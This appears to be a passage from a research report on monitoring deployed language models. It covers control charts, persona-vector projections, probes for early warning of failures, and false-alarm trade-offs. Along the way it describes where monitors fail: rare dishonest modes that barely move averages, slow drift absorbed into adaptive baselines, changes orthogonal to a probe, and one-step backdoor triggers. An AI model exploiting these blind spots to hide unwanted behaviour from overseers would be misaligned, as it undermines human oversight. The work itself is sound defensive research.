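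| | Dishonest mode in 1% of responses | Every response 2.5 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| New average | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| Responses needed to detect the change in the average | about 1,570 | 44 |
| Responses needed to see one score below 65 | 299 | about 880,000 |

The dishonest mode barely changes the average, because there are 99 normal responses for each dishonest one. The rare low scores also make the average noisier, which is why the figure is 1,570 rather than the 1,082 the formula gives. Looking for extreme scores finds the dishonest mode quickly but doesn't help detect the general decline. A monitor that stopped after 44 responses would detect the decline 95% of the time, but those responses would include a dishonest one only 36% of the time.

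The choice of prompts matters as much as the number of responses. A mode that appears in 1% of all responses could be spread evenly across prompts, or it could appear in every response to 1% of prompts. A random sample of 299 prompts, with one response each, would probably detect the mode in either case, but 299 responses to a single prompt would probably miss it in the second case.

Sampling every prompt hundreds of times takes a lot of compute. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) tried to predict how much a model's answers would vary from the activations it computes while reading the prompt. They trained their predictors on 500,000 prompts with four sampled answers each, and measured how much the answers' average activations varied. On new prompts of the same kind, the better predictor's ranking of prompts by variation had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual ranking.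 On two sets of unfamiliar prompts, the correlations were between 0.61 and 0.68. A monitor could use these predictions to decide which prompts to sample more. High variation does not by itself indicate a mixture, since answers can differ in topic or wording without any change of mode.

### Two charts for detecting drift

The calculations above are for a single test on a fixed number of responses. Monitoring a deployed model requires a test that runs continuously, and industrial statisticians developed two suitable ones in the 1950s. Both start from standardised scores *y*ᵢ, the number of standard deviations by which response *i* is above or below the baseline average. Here, a higher score means more of the unwanted trait.

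A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*C*ᵢ = max(0, *C*ᵢ₋₁ + *y*ᵢ − *k*)

The allowance *k* is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. It pulls the total back towards zero when nothing has changed. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit *h*.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, mixes each new score with the previous average:

*z*ᵢ = λ*y*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*z*ᵢ₋₁

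With λ = 0.2, the latest response has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. The alarm goes off when *z* exceeds *L*√(λ/(2 − λ)), where *L* sets how strict the chart is.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives settings at which the two charts perform almost equally well: *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 for the CUSUM, and λ = 0.2 and *L* = 2.938 for the EWMA, which puts its limit at 0.979. When set to detect changes in both directions, each chart raises a false alarm about once every 465 observations. The CUSUM takes an average of 38 observations to detect a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, and the EWMA takes 40. Both take about 10 for a shift of one standard deviation and about 4 for a shift of two. A simpler chart, which signals only when a single observation is more than three standard deviations from the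 average, would take 155, 44 and 6 observations for the same three shifts.

To see how they work, suppose the scores suddenly rise by two standard deviations, and ignore random noise. The CUSUM adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 with every response, so it reads 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0. The EWMA reads 0.40, 0.72, 0.976 and 1.18. Both cross their limits at the fourth response. A slow ramp gives a different result:

| Change in the scores | CUSUM alarm | EWMA alarm |
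|---|---|---|
| Sudden step of 2 standard deviations | Response 4 | Response 4 |
| Rise of 0.1 per response | Response 15 | Response 14 |
| Rise of 0.01 per response | Response 82 | Response 102 |

On the slowest ramp, the first 50 scores do not exceed the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM stays at zero. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and passes its limit of 5 at response 82, when the behaviour has shifted by 0.8 standard deviations. The EWMA lags about four responses behind the scores and crosses its limit at response 102, when the shift has reached 1.0 standard deviations. Real scores are noisy, which tends to bring forward the alarm for a small shift. For example, the EWMA would need 18 responses to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation without noise, but needs 10.4 on average with noise.

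The CUSUM also roughly shows how quickly the change came. At the alarm, its total has been above zero for 4 responses with the sudden step and 32 with the slowest ramp. Like any measure based on averages, it cannot distinguish a blend from a mixture. Telling them apart requires looking at the spread of the individual scores.

A CUSUM can detect a rise in a rare mode directly if it adds up log-likelihood ratios instead of scores. Suppose a model normally gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, and the operator wants to know if the rate rises to 1%. Each harmful response is ten times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the total. Each harmless response subtracts 0.009. With a limit of 5, three harmful responses set off the alarm if fewer than about 210 harmless ones come between the first and the last.

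In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) used control charts to monitor a group of AI agents. Five agents built on GPT-4o-mini stored answers to 50 questions and learned from one another. For ten of the questions, the correct answer changed over time. The researchers turned the agents' responses into embeddings and used these to summarise the whole group's state at each step as a single number. A chart with a fixed baseline, taken from steps 100 to 300, later raised repeated alarms although the agents were only learning. A chart that recalculated its baseline from the last 200 steps mostly avoided these alarms. It raised several alarms in a row when one agent began to give a set phrase instead of real answers, and did so 75% of the time within ten steps. In general, a chart that keeps updating its baseline can miss a sufficiently slow change, because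 the change gradually becomes part of the baseline.

An operator has less reason to adapt the baseline if the chatbot's weights stay fixed, but the scores may still change because the users have changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several other sources of drift, including retrieval systems, tools and refusal policies. Asking the same test questions every day would remove the users' influence, but it would miss behaviour that appears only with real users.

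### Persona vectors as a scale

Both charts need a score for every response, and a judge model can score a response only after it is written. *Persona Vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in July 2025, instead measures the model's activations before the response begins. VentureBeat reports that the work came from the Anthropic Fellows Program and covered open models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

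Chen and colleagues subtract average activations, as described in the first section, but they automated the preparation. Their pipeline generates the opposing system prompts and the questions from only a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil". Lu and colleagues later wrote prompts the same way for 240 traits, with five pairs of system prompts for each. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and they kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of responses had scores 50 or more points apart.

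The monitor predicts behaviour by projecting the model's activations onto the vector before the model answers. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a close variant on Llama-3.1-8B. For each of six traits, including sycophancy, empathy and toxicity, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 100 system prompts that asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 10. They projected the activation at the last token of the user's message onto the trait's vector. In a straight-line fit, the requested level accounted for at least 90% of the variance in the projections for every trait. *Neural Transparency* (2025) had found a similar relation with five levels.

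These results suggest the scale is graded, since a prompt that asks for moderate sycophancy produces a moderate projection. But they compare the projection with the level the prompt requested, not with how sycophantic the responses were. A model could represent an instruction accurately without following it.

The tests also compare different kinds of prompt, which is easier than predicting differences within one kind. Suppose half the prompts ask for flattery and half for honesty. The flattering prompts have an average projection of 4 and lead to an average sycophancy score of 90, while the honest ones average 0 and 10. Within each kind, the projections have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of 20, and the two are unrelated. Over all prompts, the correlation is

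*r* = (2 × 40) / √[(2² + 1²)(40² + 20²)] = 80 / 100 = 0.8

A correlation of 0.8 can therefore come from a projection that only detects which kind of prompt is in use. The operator of a deployed chatbot already knows the system prompt and needs to predict how the chatbot will behave under it, so the correlation has to hold among conversations with the same system prompt.

Even then, a projection taken before the answer cannot predict which of a hundred answers to the same prompt will be harmful, because they all start from practically the same activations. In a mixture, it can at best estimate the share of harmful answers.

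Persona vectors can also be used on training data. Chen and colleagues call their measure the projection difference, and VentureBeat describes it as highly predictive of how a dataset will change a model's behaviour. Suppose the answers in a dataset have an average projection of 3.1 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's own answers to the same questions average 1.4. Training on the dataset should then make the model more sycophantic, and a developer can look for the examples that contribute most to the gap of 1.7. The method found some problematic examples that a judge model had missed. Persona vectors also revealed changes during fine-tuning, since shifts in behaviour correlated strongly with shifts along the matching vector.

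The scale can help people as well as automatic monitors. In an experiment with 246 participants, Karny and colleagues showed some of them the projections for the six traits while they talked to a chatbot. These participants predicted and evaluated its behaviour moderately better than those who saw only the chat. A display that updated after every turn worked better than a static one.

### Can a projection give early warning?

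A projection can warn of a change before it appears in the responses if the log odds build up gradually, as they do in the account by Bigelow and colleagues. Suppose the log odds of a harmful reply start at −6 and rise by 1 with each turn:

| Turn | Log odds | Probability of a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 2 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | −2 | 12% |
| 6 | −1 | 27% |
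| 7 | 0 | 50% |

If the projection tracks the log odds, an alarm at −3 goes off three turns before harmful replies become as likely as harmless ones. In 97% of conversations, it goes off before any harmful reply has appeared. If the fit is good, the crossover formula described earlier could also predict how many more examples would bring the odds to even.

A trigger that acts in one step leaves no such interval. If one string raises the log odds from −9 to +3, all the earlier readings would have looked normal. A projection taken after the prompt but before the response may still reveal the change, as the defection probes did for deliberate backdoors. That leaves time to block the response, but not to prevent the model from entering the mode.

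Early signs of misalignment can also appear during training. In GPT-4o, for example, the toxic persona feature was already more active when the measured misalignment rate was still zero.

How often do such signs appear in practice? The most careful test concerns a simpler failure than a change of persona. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, studied responses that fall into a repetition loop and stay there until they reach the length limit. They trained linear probes to flag tokens from 256 tokens before the loop onwards, and set the alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would raise a false alarm. The table covers the loops that each probe detected, which was nearly all of them:

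| Model | First alarm before the loop | Same for random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

In some models, internal warning signs can precede a sudden failure. Part of the apparent warning in Apertus and Llama may come from response length, because loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended.

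AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, would not have revealed these differences, because all three probes scored above 0.99. A rule that flagged only the last token of any response that reached the length limit also scored above 0.99, even though it gives no warning. A high AUROC shows that a monitor can identify which finished responses failed, but not whether it could have warned anyone in time.

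Warnings from the text alone did worse in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026). Şenol had three models track quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. The coherence of the models' reasoning fell far less, and repeated answers became more similar, though Şenol could measure this similarity fully in only one model. Once a model had the wrong figure, it could go on reasoning consistently from it. None of the five detectors, which included CUSUM and EWMA, gave a robust early warning across models.

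Some of that failure was statistical, because a single conversation of 100 turns contained only enough data to reveal very large drops. Even an informative measure might have failed. The study did not use activations, and falling accuracy is not the same as a change of persona, but the study does show that a model's behaviour can get much worse while its replies remain fluent and consistent.

### False alarms

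Lowering the alarm threshold gives earlier warnings and more false ones. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used a classical result to calculate the best possible compromise for detecting the first token of a made-up claim. If the detector may raise one false alarm every γ tokens on average, and each token after the change supplies an average amount of evidence *D*, the delay is at least about

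ln γ / *D*

Itkin estimated *D* at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens for one false alarm per 100 tokens. Allowing only one false alarm per 10,000 tokens would double the minimum delay to 2.6 tokens. The best real detectors were much slower, taking 11 to 13 tokens, and caught fewer than a third of the changes. Responses averaged about 120 tokens, so one false alarm per 100 tokens meant roughly one per clean response, which would be far too many for a product.

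Checking a task repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, notes that a 5% chance per check becomes 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, over ten independent checks of the same task. An operator who wants false alarms on at most 5% of tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate over the whole task.

When failures are rare, most alarms can also be false even if the false-positive rate looks low. De Negri and colleagues found 116 loops among roughly 3,650 Apertus responses. The probe caught all of them, but it also flagged 5.6% of the healthy responses, or about 200, so nearly two thirds of its alarms were false.

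A low false-alarm rate needs a lot of data to establish. Gao gives the smallest number of independent harmless cases that can justify a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most α, at 95% confidence:

*m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

This is the same formula used to spot a rare mode. It requires 59 cases for a rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. One of Gao's experiments had 23 cases, too few for even a 10% rate, so the monitor was not allowed to raise alarms.

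### New inputs and missing traits

A threshold that works on one set of inputs may fail on another. Gao tested whether probes could predict when an agent would obey instructions planted in the web pages, emails and similar material it read. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as inconclusive, but a probe that misses all 38 is not ready for use.

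False-alarm rates can also fall below the intended level on new inputs. De Negri and colleagues measured rates below 1% on two new sources of prompts, compared with an intended 5%. But the share of detected loops whose first alarm came before the loop also fell, from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral. A low false-alarm rate on new inputs is therefore not evidence that a monitor still works.

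Persona vectors have a related problem, because any new system prompt could add a constant offset to the readings, like the one that caused errors in the probe for sycophantic modes. On a chart, the offset would look like a sudden change in the trait. The operator therefore needs a separate baseline for each system prompt, or at least a check that the readings still match the behaviour. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single calibrated threshold can be as useful in practice as more complicated methods, but adds that the quality of the signal limits how well the monitor can work.

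A projection also misses any change at right angles to its direction. For example, adding (−4, 3) to the activations doesn't change their projection onto the vector (3, 4) from the first section, however much the behaviour changes. Monitoring more traits could catch more of these changes, but it would also raise more false alarms. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* prepared vectors for 53 traits. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless response would set off at least one alarm 93% of the time. Keeping the total at 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% for each trait, and by Gao's formula, establishing that rate would take nearly 3,200 independent harmless cases.

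Even a long list of traits covers only those that somebody thought of. A more general monitor could measure how far the activations are from their usual range in any direction, as the comparison with a clean reference model does. But it could raise false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble a trigger.
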